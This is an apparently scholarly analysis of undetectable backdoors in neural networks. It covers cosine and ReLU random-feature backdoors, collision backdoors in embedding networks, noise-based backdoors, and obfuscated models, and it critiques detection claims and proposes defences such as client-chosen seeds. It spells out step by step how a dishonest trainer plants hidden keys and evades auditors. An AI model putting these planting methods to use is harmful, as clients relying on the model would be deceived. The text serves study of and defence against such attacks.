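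Choudhary and colleagues adopt this weaker standard and call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero. If the planted clique conjecture holds and k is sufficiently far below √D, the ReLU backdoor can meet this standard for a suitably small θ. Their assumption also includes k = √D, but it cannot hold there when m = D, because it would allow θ to grow slowly without limit, and the eigenvalue test detects any θ above 1.

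Reducing θ to hide the backdoor also reduces the key's already small advantage over other vectors. With D = m = 10,000 and k = 10, the planted coordinates don't stand out if their variance is at most two standard errors above 1, which limits θ to about 0.28. The key then has the same effect as an unrelated perpendicular vector 13% longer. If k is a fixed power of D below √D and m stays proportional to D, the permitted θ tends to zero as the network grows, and the key's advantage disappears. At θ = 0 there is nothing left to detect, but adding λν still raises the average feature, as adding almost any other vector of that length would.

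## What can the key holder do that an attacker without the key cannot?

In the ReLU network, almost any vector of the key's length has much the same effect as the key. For the cosine network, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a backdoored network can look just like one that resists adversarial examples, even though the key holder can turn any input into an adversarial example. They also say that the key requires a far smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Neither claim shows that the key gives its holder an advantage, because an attacker without it might do just as well.

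### Networks that only look robust

The robustness argument is about an idealised training algorithm. Its classifiers have no adversarial examples within some distance r, but the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor whose key is shorter than r. Goldwasser and colleagues call this possibility a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness.

The logic is sound, but it requires an honest algorithm that is both robust and open to such a backdoor. Suppose an efficient check can prove that each honest classifier has no adversarial examples within r. A backdoored classifier with a key shorter than r would fail this check, so the backdoor would not be white-box undetectable. The roadblock therefore affects only algorithms whose classifiers are robust in a way that nobody can efficiently verify.

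The cosine network is not an example of such an algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks, and note that the trainer may fit the output weights with a method for certifiably robust linear classifiers. But that method protects only against small changes to the features, and even a modest change to the input changes the features completely.

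The claim about the size of the change relies on the key being shorter than √D. But √D is only an upper limit on how far a typical input is from the decision boundary. The nearest adversarial example may be much closer, so an attacker without the key may need a change smaller than the key.

### Christ and Gunn's objection

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder's adversarial examples with the best that an efficient attacker can find without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. They report, without giving a derivation, that the cosine backdoor's strength is below 1, and they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

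The kernel formula is enough to check the objection, though none of the papers contains this calculation. If an attacker adds a vector δ in a random direction to the input x, the feature values at x and x + δ have correlation ρ = exp(−2π²‖δ‖²) across the random features. If the weighted sums at the two inputs are roughly Gaussian and also have correlation ρ, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

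| Change to the input | Correlation | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, length 0.1 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Random direction, length 0.2 | 0.45 | 35% |
| Random direction, length 0.3 | 0.17 | 45% |
| Random direction, length 0.5 | 0.007 | 50% |
| Random direction, length 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| Random direction, length 6.3 | 10⁻³⁴³ | 50% |
| Key with k = 10, length 6.3 | about −1 | almost 100% |

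A random change of length 1 scrambles the features, so the new decision is equally likely to go either way. Training doesn't prevent this, because the attacker picks the direction after training and the output weights are unrelated to it. Even a very confident decision can be changed this way, because with 1,200 features the weighted sum is at most about 35, and the part of it that remains after the change is far smaller than the random variation of about 0.7.

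The attacker can run the network on the altered input and try another direction if the decision stays the same. This takes two tries on average, and the chance of failing twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The change has length 1, while the key in this example has length 6.3. If you define strength for sign flips as the first length divided by the second, it is at most 0.16.

The key's sparsity doesn't give its holder an advantage either. Adding 1 to one coordinate of the input x changes each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 1, which scrambles the features as well as the key does. The attacker can then try other coordinates and amounts.

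An attacker who has the weights can do better still by following the slope of the weighted sum. If the output weights are unrelated to the features, the slope is about 4.4√D and a typical weighted sum is 0.7. Reaching the decision boundary then takes a change of about 0.16/√D, or 0.02 for 64 inputs, which is about 300 times shorter than the key. This estimate is rough because training can make the slope gentler and the sums larger.

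The experiments fit the calculation. Collins and colleagues found that a random key flipped 48.9% of predictions, while the real key flipped 86.9%. They took the difference as evidence of a working backdoor "rather than a generic instability in the classifier". But the random key's rate of about one half is what an unstable classifier would produce, since a random change would flip few predictions in a stable one.

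If a random key flips a given prediction 48.9% of the time, at least one of three independent random keys would flip it with probability 86.7%, almost the real key's rate. With ten keys, the probability would reach 99.9%, the rate Collins and colleagues measured after making the layers thinner. Random noise also reduced van Harskamp's cosine network to coin-toss accuracy.

### Why rescaling the weights does not help

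The trainer could try to make the network less sensitive by multiplying every first-layer vector by some s below 1. The kernel then becomes exp(−2π²s²‖δ‖²), and an attacker needs a random change 1/s times as long. The key must also be 1/s times as long, because its inner products with the shrunken vectors must still be close to half-integers, so the ratio between the two lengths stays the same.

Shortening the key without rescaling the weights makes the backdoor easier to detect. A random change of the key's length γ leaves a correlation of exp(−2π²γ²), and the same factor determines how much the planted layers alter the variance along the secret direction. If this factor is tiny, the covariance test fails to detect the backdoor, but random changes of the key's length scramble the output.

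For most decisions to survive a random change, γ would have to be about 0.1. The layers nearest the centre would then be at distance 5 from it, and the variance along the secret direction would be 25 instead of 1, which an auditor would find immediately. A well-hidden key in a cosine network therefore can't be stronger than ordinary adversarial examples.

### What the key is still good for

The key holder can change the network's output on practically every input without testing any changes first. This matters when an attacker cannot run the network. If a bank keeps its classifier private and accepts one application per customer, a random change to a refused customer's application gets it approved about half the time, while a change made with the key almost always succeeds.

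If 20 applications are far apart relative to the kernel's width, the probability that the same random change flips the decisions on all of them is about one in a million. An attacker without the key also cannot efficiently compute a change that reverses every feature, because that would amount to detecting the backdoor.

So Snoogle does have something to sell, but it's convenience rather than the ability to reach decisions that are otherwise out of reach.

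### Collisions instead of flipped decisions

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that provably gives the key holder an advantage. Their key lets the holder change the input while keeping the output almost the same, instead of reversing the output as the cosine key does. They call the original and changed inputs a collision.

Collisions matter in embedding networks, which turn each image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. Other software then compares the lists, for example to recognise a face or find copies of a picture. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could cause false matches and missed detections in these systems.

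Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and D columns, where m is much smaller than D. Its entries are standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes them.
2. The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is always between a fixed lower and a fixed upper multiple of the distance between the corresponding first-layer results.
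3. The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind approximately preserve the distances between any moderate number of fixed points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so engineers use them to compress data. The cosine network meets neither of the first two conditions, because it needs at least as many features as inputs and the cosine function can give distant inputs the same value.

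Ordinary ReLU units break the second condition too, because they turn all negative numbers into zero. Leaky ReLU units meet it by multiplying negative numbers by a small slope, commonly 0.01. The later layers can be trained freely as long as no layer reduces the number of dimensions or shrinks some directions far more than others.

The third condition makes collisions hard to find. Since A has fewer rows than columns, some nonzero real vectors v satisfy Av = 0, and anyone can calculate one by elimination. Adding v to an input would leave the output unchanged. But v generally has fractional entries, and after they are rounded to whole numbers, Av is no longer zero.

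### How the trainer draws the matrix

The key is a vector z whose D entries are all +1 or −1, and the trainer draws A so that Az is almost zero:

1. Choose the signs in z at random.
2. For each row, draw a target b from a Gaussian distribution with variance D, restricted to values between −κ√D and κ√D, where κ is a very small number.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector v, and add the same multiple of z to it that makes its inner product with z equal to b. The row is a = v + ((b − ⟨v, z⟩)/D)z.

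Suppose D = 4, z = (1, −1, −1, 1) and v = (0.312, −1.104, 0.386, 0.789). The inner product of v and z is 1.819. If b = 0.003, the trainer adds −0.454z, which gives the row (−0.142, −0.650, 0.840, 0.335), whose inner product with z is 0.003. With more inputs the correction to each entry is smaller, typically about 1/√D, or 0.036 for an image of 784 pixels.

To use the backdoor, the key holder replaces x with x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is nearly zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. Larger multiples of z also work, but the error grows in proportion. The key holder can only add multiples of z, which is a fixed, random-looking pattern, so they can't use the backdoor to make a photograph of a boot produce almost the same numbers as a chosen photograph of a shirt.

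### Why even unlimited computing power does not reveal the planting

Honest matrices also have vectors like z, but nobody knows them. For a given sign vector, each row's inner product is Gaussian with standard deviation √D, so it lies within κ√D of zero with probability of about 0.8κ. There are 2^D sign vectors, and all m rows must cancel at once. The expected number of suitable vectors is therefore about

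2^D · (0.8κ)^m.

This number is 1 when κ is about 1.25 · 2^(−D/m), or 0.0012 for D = 100 and m = 10. If κ is somewhat above this value, a typical honest matrix has many such vectors, and the dishonest trainer knows one of them. By contrast, an honest cosine network almost never has a vector that works as a key.

The planted matrices are not distributed exactly like honest ones. The procedure is twice as likely to produce a matrix with twice as many suitable sign vectors, because the trainer could have started from any of them. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore have to show that the number of suitable vectors is nearly the same for almost every matrix.

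The proof uses pairs of sign vectors. If two vectors have overlap ρ (their inner product divided by D), the probability that both cancel is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) times its value for independent vectors. For most pairs, ρ² is about 1/D, so this factor is about 1 + m/(2D), which is close to 1 when m is much smaller than D. The factor is much larger for very similar vectors, but such pairs are too rare to matter as long as κ is above the limit.

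Theorem 7 of the paper bounds the total variation distance between the complete honest and backdoored networks by Õ(√(m/D)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any detector can have, however long it runs. The bound covers the whole model because the later layers depend on the planting only through A.

### How much stronger is the key?

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of this backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest distance between the outputs of two different inputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. Theorem 7 gives a strength of at least about

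a^L · 2^(D/m) / (√D · m^(½+ε) · c^(L−1)),

where L is the number of layers and a is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative numbers. The number c limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions, with 1 meaning perfectly even, and ε is any positive constant.

The factor 2^(D/m) reflects how closely the key cancels the rows. The limit on the attacker comes from the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero vector x of bounded whole numbers for which every entry of Ax is smaller than m^(−ε). Earlier work, including *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, derived this from the hardness of lattice problems. The 2022 paper uses lattice hardness to hide the backdoor, whereas this construction hides it without any unproven assumption and uses lattice hardness to stop others from finding a rival key.

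This argument needs more than a small distance between the distributions. If the distance is 0.1, an attacker might fail on honest matrices and still succeed on a tenth of the planted ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out with the Rényi divergence, which limits how much likelier an event can be under one distribution than under another. An attacker who finds rival keys for a fraction p of planted matrices must also find them for at least roughly a fraction p² of honest matrices, which would contradict the hardness assumption if p is not negligible.

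(The published proof leaves out a factor of √D in the key holder's error. It also sets the attacker's limit lower than necessary by the same factor, so the final ratio is correct.)

The paper's illustrative setting has m = √D and L = D^(1/4), which makes the strength grow exponentially in √D. For D = 10,000, there are 100 rows and ten layers, and 2^(D/m) is about 10³⁰. Ten leaky ReLU layers with slope 0.01 divide the strength by 10²⁰, and the terms √D and √m divide it by another 1,000. Leaving out constants and the ε, the guaranteed strength is about 13 million if c = 1 and 25,000 if c = 2. For c = 10 it is only 0.01, although the theorem's asymptotic version allows c to be as large as 79 at this size. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on c, that is, on how evenly the later layers stretch their inputs.

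### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their network turns a picture into an embedding, and its frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns. An extra term in the training objective kept the later layers close to stretching all directions equally. A linear classifier on the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

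They chose embeddings because an ordinary classifier for ten types of clothing would have to reduce the number of dimensions again at the end, which the second condition forbids. Collisions in such a classifier would also give the key holder no advantage, since anyone can find two different boots that receive the same label.

They added a scaled-up version of z to make the change larger. To keep the pixel values between 0 and 255, they first made all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

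The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. With D/m about 3, 2^(D/m) is only 8.4, while √(Dm) is 448. A strength above 1 would need a much smaller κ than statistical secrecy allows. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make the distances orders of magnitude smaller, depending on the parameters, and leave the exact statistical distance for future work.

A second experiment used matrices with 100 columns and compared the planted key with the best results of three algorithms that didn't know it. One algorithm changed only the input whose column in the matrix was shortest. Another rounded an exact real-valued solution to signs, and the third was a search method from earlier work.

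The next table shows the length of Az for the planted vector and the shortest result of the three algorithms. The last column shows the typical length if κ is as small as statistical secrecy permits, calculated separately using the formula for the number of suitable vectors. This calculation assumes entries with variance 1/100, which fits the reported lengths.

| Rows m | Planted key in the experiment | Best of the three algorithms | Planted key at the statistical limit |
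|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 0.39 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength in these experiments at roughly 10⁹, and the ratios in the table are 2 to 4 × 10⁸. However, these keys are far too good to be statistically hidden. An honest matrix with 10 rows would contain a vector this good with a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹, so a detector with unlimited time could search for one and recognise that it was planted. At the limit of statistical hiding, the strength against the same algorithms would be about 13 with 10 rows and below 1 with 20 or 30.

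Such a small κ gives up statistical secrecy, but the paper calls it plausible that no efficient test could detect the planting. In its experiments on matrices with up to 50 columns, LLL failed to find the planted vector when D was 10m/3 and κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Beyond 50 columns, according to the paper, rounding errors should defeat LLL whatever κ is.

Rounding errors are a limitation of the software, however, because LLL can also run with exact arithmetic. A rough estimate suggests that it would then find some of these keys. An attacker can turn the search into a shortest-vector problem in a 100-dimensional lattice. The planted vector has a length of about 10, while the shortest vector in a random lattice with the same density of points would have a length of about 240 for m = 20 and 2,400 for m = 30. In 100 dimensions, LLL usually finds a vector that is shorter than the others by a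 factor of about ten. If this estimate holds, an attacker could recover the key in both cases, and the key holder would have no advantage.

### Small for every detector, or negligible for efficient ones?

The 2026 backdoor is statistically undetectable, but an efficient detector can do slightly better than chance by adding up the squared entries of A. The same test gives an advantage against the ReLU backdoor. The planted rows have almost no component along z, so the total is about m lower than it would be for honest weights. With D = 10,000 and m = 100, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest weights, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and 999,900 for planted ones. The detector's advantage is then about 0.03.

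Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test is close to the best possible, because its advantage is on the order of √(m/D) and no detector can exceed that by more than a logarithmic factor. For the Fashion-MNIST network, its advantage is about 0.16, so an auditor given an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability would guess correctly 58% of the time.

An advantage of √(m/D) isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, which matters if one trainer delivers many models. With D = 10,000 and m = 100, an auditor could combine the totals from about 1,800 independently drawn networks, and the shortfall would then be three standard errors. For the cosine backdoor, no efficient auditor can collect enough evidence from any polynomial number of models, provided the lattice assumption holds. If a client buys only one large model, the 2026 guarantee may reassure the dishonest trainer more,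 because it would hold even if someone found an efficient algorithm for lattice problems, although the key's advantage over other attackers would be lost.

### Using the key as proof of ownership

An honest trainer could plant the same key to prove later that they made the network. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a public check that queries the network twice, on the all-zero input and on z, and accepts if the two outputs are close enough. The check doesn't require access to the weights. Under the hardness assumption, nobody who has only the network can produce another vector that passes.

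This simple proof works only once because it reveals z to the checker. The trainer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that they know z without revealing it. Such proofs are slow for general computations, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the check only requires running the network twice.

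## How much does the result depend on the training algorithm?

The cosine backdoor's planted weights stay hidden under any honest training algorithm that draws independent Gaussian vectors for the first layer and then processes them efficiently. For the key to work, the later processing must also preserve the sign flip.

### Which parts of the algorithm can change

The backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues works whatever data and method the bank uses to fit the output weights, even if the method is certifiably robust. It also works if the bank discards some of the features and refits the output weights on the rest, because the trigger flips the sign of each planted feature independently of the others.

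However, the formula in the 2022 paper has no intercept, a constant that many linear classifiers add to the weighted sum S. With an intercept c, the decision depends on the sign of S + c, and the key changes that sum to −S + c. Suppose c = −1 because the bank refuses most applications. An application with S = 0.4 has a total of −0.6, so the bank refuses it. Adding the key changes the total to −1.4, and the bank still refuses. The key turns a refusal into an approval only if S is below −1. Subtracting each feature's average before fitting, a common preparation step, has the same effect as an intercept.

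With ten classes, the key holder cannot choose which class the key produces. The network computes ten weighted sums and outputs the class with the largest. The key reverses the signs of all ten sums, so the network outputs the class that originally had the lowest score.

The key also depends on the cosine changing sign after half a cycle. A sine or a square wave would work equally well, but a ReLU would not. Goldwasser and colleagues speculate that their general approach could work with other activation functions and weight distributions.

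The weights have to be Gaussian because the lattice theorem compares the planted vectors with Gaussian ones. Random Fourier features can approximate other kernels if the trainer draws the weights from other distributions. The Laplacian kernel, for example, needs Cauchy weights, which are very large more often than Gaussian weights are. A dishonest trainer could convert planted Gaussian numbers into Cauchy numbers one at a time, and the result would still be undetectable. But the conversion would move the inner products with the key away from half-integers.

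For the key to be useful, the network also needs more features than inputs. If m is smaller than D, anyone with the weights can solve the equations ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ = ½ for all the features at once, and the solution v flips every feature exactly. With half as many features as inputs, v has a length of only about 0.5, far shorter than Snoogle's key. The honest algorithm in the 2022 paper uses enough features to avoid this, but a narrower network might not.

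### Orthogonal and quasi-random features

Some trainers improve on independent draws by spreading the weight vectors more evenly. For orthogonal random features, the trainer draws the vectors in blocks of D and makes the vectors in each block perpendicular to each other. It draws each vector's length from the same distribution as the length of a Gaussian vector. Each vector on its own is then exactly Gaussian, but the vectors are no longer independent.

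Snoogle could not pass off independently planted vectors as orthogonal ones, because in 10,000 dimensions the inner product of two independent vectors is typically about 100, while that of two vectors from the same orthogonal block is 0.

Snoogle could instead make the planted vectors orthogonal with Gram–Schmidt and then redraw their lengths. The result would be undetectable, because the same steps turn ordinary Gaussian vectors into exactly the honest orthogonal features. But Gram–Schmidt subtracts parts of the earlier vectors from the later ones, which moves the inner products with the key away from half-integers.

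Another way of planting orthogonal features might keep the key working, but the 2022 proof would not cover it, because the lattice theorem assumes independent draws. If the network has only one block, a secret key is pointless, because anyone with the weights can calculate the vector ½ Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖², which has a length of about 0.5 and an inner product of exactly ½ with every gᵢ.

Quasi-random features leave even less room for tampering. The trainer takes points from a fixed sequence that fills space evenly and converts them into Gaussian numbers, so an auditor can recompute every weight. In some versions, the trainer first shifts all the points by the same random vector, but the auditor can work out this shift from the first point and check the others. Planting pancakes requires choosing every vector separately, which this method does not allow.

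### What further training does to the key

Most neural-network training also adjusts the first layer. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose the bank trains the network it received from Snoogle this way.

Retraining the network does not make the backdoor detectable. If a test could detect it after retraining, an auditor could detect the original backdoor by retraining the network and running that test, which would contradict the original backdoor's undetectability. The same argument covers pruning, rounding the weights and any other efficient processing. It does not establish whether the key still works after these changes.

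With k = 100, the key has length 20. If a weight vector moves by 0.0125 along the key's direction, its inner product with the key changes by 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25, or a quarter of a cycle. If the inner product goes from 7.5 to 7.75, for example, the key no longer turns the feature cos A into −cos A. It turns it into sin A, which is as likely to have the same sign as cos A as the opposite sign. If the vector moves by 0.025, the inner product changes by half a cycle, and the key leaves the feature unchanged.

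A typical weight is about 1 in size, so these are small changes. The next table shows what happens if retraining changes every weight by an independent random amount. The percentages come from the same correlation formula used for random changes to the input.

| Typical change to each weight | Typical shift of a feature, in cycles | Ordinary decisions the key still flips | Confident decisions (weighted sum of 3) the key still flips |
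|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 0.0125 | 0.25 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 50% | 51% |

Gradient descent's changes to the weights are not independent, however. For each training example, the gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input, so training changes the vector only by adding linear combinations of the training inputs. If the key is perpendicular to all of these inputs, its inner products with the weight vectors never change, and it survives any amount of plain gradient descent.

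The key is perpendicular to the training data if some pixels are black in every training image and the key changes only those pixels. A trainer who knows the data could also choose a random key perpendicular to it. The lattice argument would still apply, as long as the perpendicular directions span enough dimensions. But the altered inputs would differ from the training data in a way that real inputs never do, which might make them easy to spot.

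Many trainers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by the same factor at each step. If the key is perpendicular to the data, its holder could lengthen it to offset the total shrinkage.

Width probably helps the key survive retraining. In a wide network, each feature contributes little to the output, so retraining can change the output substantially while moving each weight vector only slightly. The ReLU key is less fragile regardless of width, because most of its effect comes from increasing the input's norm and doesn't depend on the planted weights.

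### The persistence theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open to what extent the cosine and ReLU backdoors can survive gradient descent. They do prove a persistence theorem, but for networks with a special structure. They call a network persistent if the gradient of the training error is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

By a theorem in the paper, any network can be converted into a persistent one, which computes the same function but isn't changed by gradient descent. The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can change that copy's output, but the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't change the result either. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero whatever loss function the client uses.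 The new network is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

Most natural versions of the paper's signature-based backdoor persist through further training by gradient descent, for a related reason. On any input without a valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures outputs a negative value, which a final ReLU or threshold unit turns into zero. The gradient for the weights in that part is then also zero, so training on such inputs leaves them unchanged.

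The theorem does not give the cosine network a backdoor that is both persistent and white-box undetectable. An auditor would see the three identical copies, which the honest algorithm never produces, and the bank would notice that retraining had no effect. The proof also relies on copies that output exactly 0 or 1. Networks of such threshold units have a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the copies, so people rarely train them by gradient descent.

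### Honest models that are obfuscated

In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks by changing what counts as an honest model. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, they considered trainers who obfuscate every network before releasing it, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same results but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data.

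Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic technique which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. The honest trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The dishonest trainer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

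The backdoored circuit computes a slightly different function from the original, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. A standard cryptographic argument extends it to this case. Suppose the circuit checks the input for a secret string of λ bits, but contains only the 2λ-bit string that a pseudorandom generator produced from that secret. No efficient test can distinguish this longer string from a truly random one.

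If the longer string were truly random, the chance that some secret matched it would be at most 2^(−λ). The check would then almost certainly never succeed, so the circuit would compute the original function, and obfuscation would hide the check. Kalavasis and colleagues also use digital signatures, so someone who has seen altered inputs cannot produce new ones, whereas a single altered input reveals the cosine key.

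Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem covers any training method, including methods that train every layer. The key holder can choose the model's output by changing each input number only slightly. But the backdoor is undetectable only when the model is compared with honest models that are also obfuscated. An obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary trained one, so a bank expecting ordinary weights would immediately notice the difference. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors are possible for every training procedure. Choudhary and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

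### Honest models with added noise

Choudhary and colleagues start with an image classifier that someone has already trained. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and one or more fully connected layers turn these into a score for each class. The trained weights do not follow any known distribution, so there is no equivalent of the Gaussian vectors in a random-feature network. The attack creates one by adding noise:

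1. Choose some columns of a fully connected layer's weight matrix, where each column holds the weights of one unit. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every weight in them. The resulting noised copy serves as the honest model.
2. For the backdoored model, add the same kind of noise, plus a random multiple of a secret sparse direction to each chosen column. The multiples have standard deviation σ.
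3. Find a faint pattern, the trigger, that moves the encoder's output along the secret direction when someone adds it to an image. In the last layer, give the largest multiple to the target class, so that the trigger raises its score the most.

If there are several fully connected layers, the units with the largest positive multiples in one layer define the secret direction for the next.

Subtracting the original weights from the altered columns and dividing by τ gives ordinary Gaussian vectors for the noised copy. For the backdoored model, it gives vectors whose variance along the secret direction is 1 + θ, where θ = σ²/τ². Distinguishing the two is the sparse PCA problem, with one sample for each altered column, so detection is hard even if the detector knows the original weights.

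Choudhary and colleagues also have to show that the noise does no harm. They assume that, for almost every input, the highest class score exceeds the second-highest by at least a fixed margin. If the noise changes each score by less than half that margin, the highest score stays the highest, so the noised copy makes the same predictions as the original and has no backdoor that the original lacked. In their tests, the copy and the original agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

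The attack was tested on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger changed each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. The experiments also included an attempt to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the fully connected layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Data set and network | Accuracy of noised copy | Accuracy of backdoored model | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
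|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
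| GTSRB, small convolutional network | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Attack success exceeded 93% for all three networks on CIFAR-10 but was lower in most of the other settings. Fine-tuning quickly restored most of the lost accuracy, but its effect on the backdoor varied widely. A client who sees the accuracy recover therefore can't conclude that the backdoor is gone.

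Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing backdoored models from noised copies. Choudhary and colleagues call this close to random guessing, which they say would score 0 on average. But they compared only ten models of each kind per setting and ignored the sign of the difference, so random guessing would also average above 0. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16.

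If you keep the signs, the overall mean falls to about 0.05. One of the three, FeatureRE, flagged either every model or none in most settings. Another, UNICORN, did better in some settings. On SVHN, it flagged 90% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models and 40% of the noised copies.

### Is a noised copy a fair comparison?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noised copy because the copy behaves like the original. If no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the copy, the detector must usually accept the backdoored model too.

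This rules out an efficient detector that judges every possible model correctly, but an auditor doesn't need one. Suppliers do not normally add noise to finished weights, so an auditor who could recognise the noise could reject every model that contains it and would rarely reject one from an honest supplier. The proof does not show that the noise is hard to recognise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noised weights do not follow a naturally occurring distribution.

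Choudhary and colleagues reply that a detector's advantage against the noised copy carries over to the original, since the two make nearly identical predictions. That is true of detectors that use only predictions, but a white-box detector also has access to the weights. In a random-feature network, the honest algorithm needs the random numbers to build its features, whereas here the noise is added only to make the proof work.

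In the experiments, the backdoored models often differ detectably even from the noised copies. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the copies averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored models averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. An auditor who rejected every model below 93% would catch most of the backdoored ones and almost never reject a copy. The paper's definition allows this test because the detector has access to the data. The test would not work for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy differed by only 0.2 points.

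The planted signal is also far stronger than the theorem allows. The hardness assumption requires θ/k to be small compared with √(log D/m), where D is now the number of inputs to the layer and m the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 512 inputs and ten columns, this limit is about 0.8, but the paper reports values of θ/k between 419 and 1,164 for ResNet-18. Choudhary and colleagues consider the results compatible with the asymptotic condition because the ratio does not grow systematically with layer size, but this does not guarantee that the backdoor is hard to detect in a network of this size.

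An auditor who has the original weights can see this by dividing each of the 5,120 differences by τ, squaring the results and adding them up. For a noised copy, the total is about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. With k = 22, the planted direction adds more than 90,000 to the total on average.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, rather than adding such noise. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect the change. In their experiments, the trigger made the network classify 85% to 100% of images from one chosen class as another, and the backdoor lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The trigger usually still worked after the weights were pruned, clipped or altered with noise. Neural Cleanse, one of the three detectors that Choudhary and colleagues used, did not reliably find the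 backdoor in any setting.

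## What protects a user who cannot detect the backdoor?

Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their attack that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already urged in 2022. The client of a cosine network has several options, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and the key changes the input a lot.

### Who draws the random numbers?

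A proof that Snoogle trained correctly doesn't help the bank unless it also covers the random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to cover them:

1. The client supplies the random numbers.
2. The trainer proves that they sampled the numbers correctly.
3. Several servers, at least one of them honest, toss coins jointly.

The bank can easily supply the numbers by sending Snoogle a seed of 256 random bits. Both sides expand the seed into the first-layer weights with the same public pseudorandom generator, and the bank checks that the delivered weights match its own.

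A seed offers protection that a published record of random numbers doesn't, because the seed is much shorter than the first layer it generates. The first layer of Collins and colleagues' network has 76,800 weights, or about 2.5 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A record with one random number per weight is about as long, so even a planted first layer has a matching record, which Snoogle can calculate backwards from the weights. But 256-bit seeds can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different first layers, such a tiny fraction of all possible ones that almost certainly none is the layer Snoogle wants. If the bank picks the seed, Snoogle can't choose even among those layers.

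Even if Snoogle picked the seed, it would gain little by searching for a favourable one. It could fix a key, try a trillion seeds and keep the one whose vectors suit the key best. With 1,200 features, that key would flip about 55% of decisions, compared with 50% for a random vector of the same length. However, Snoogle must not pick the generator, because it could design one that produces pancakes from any seed.

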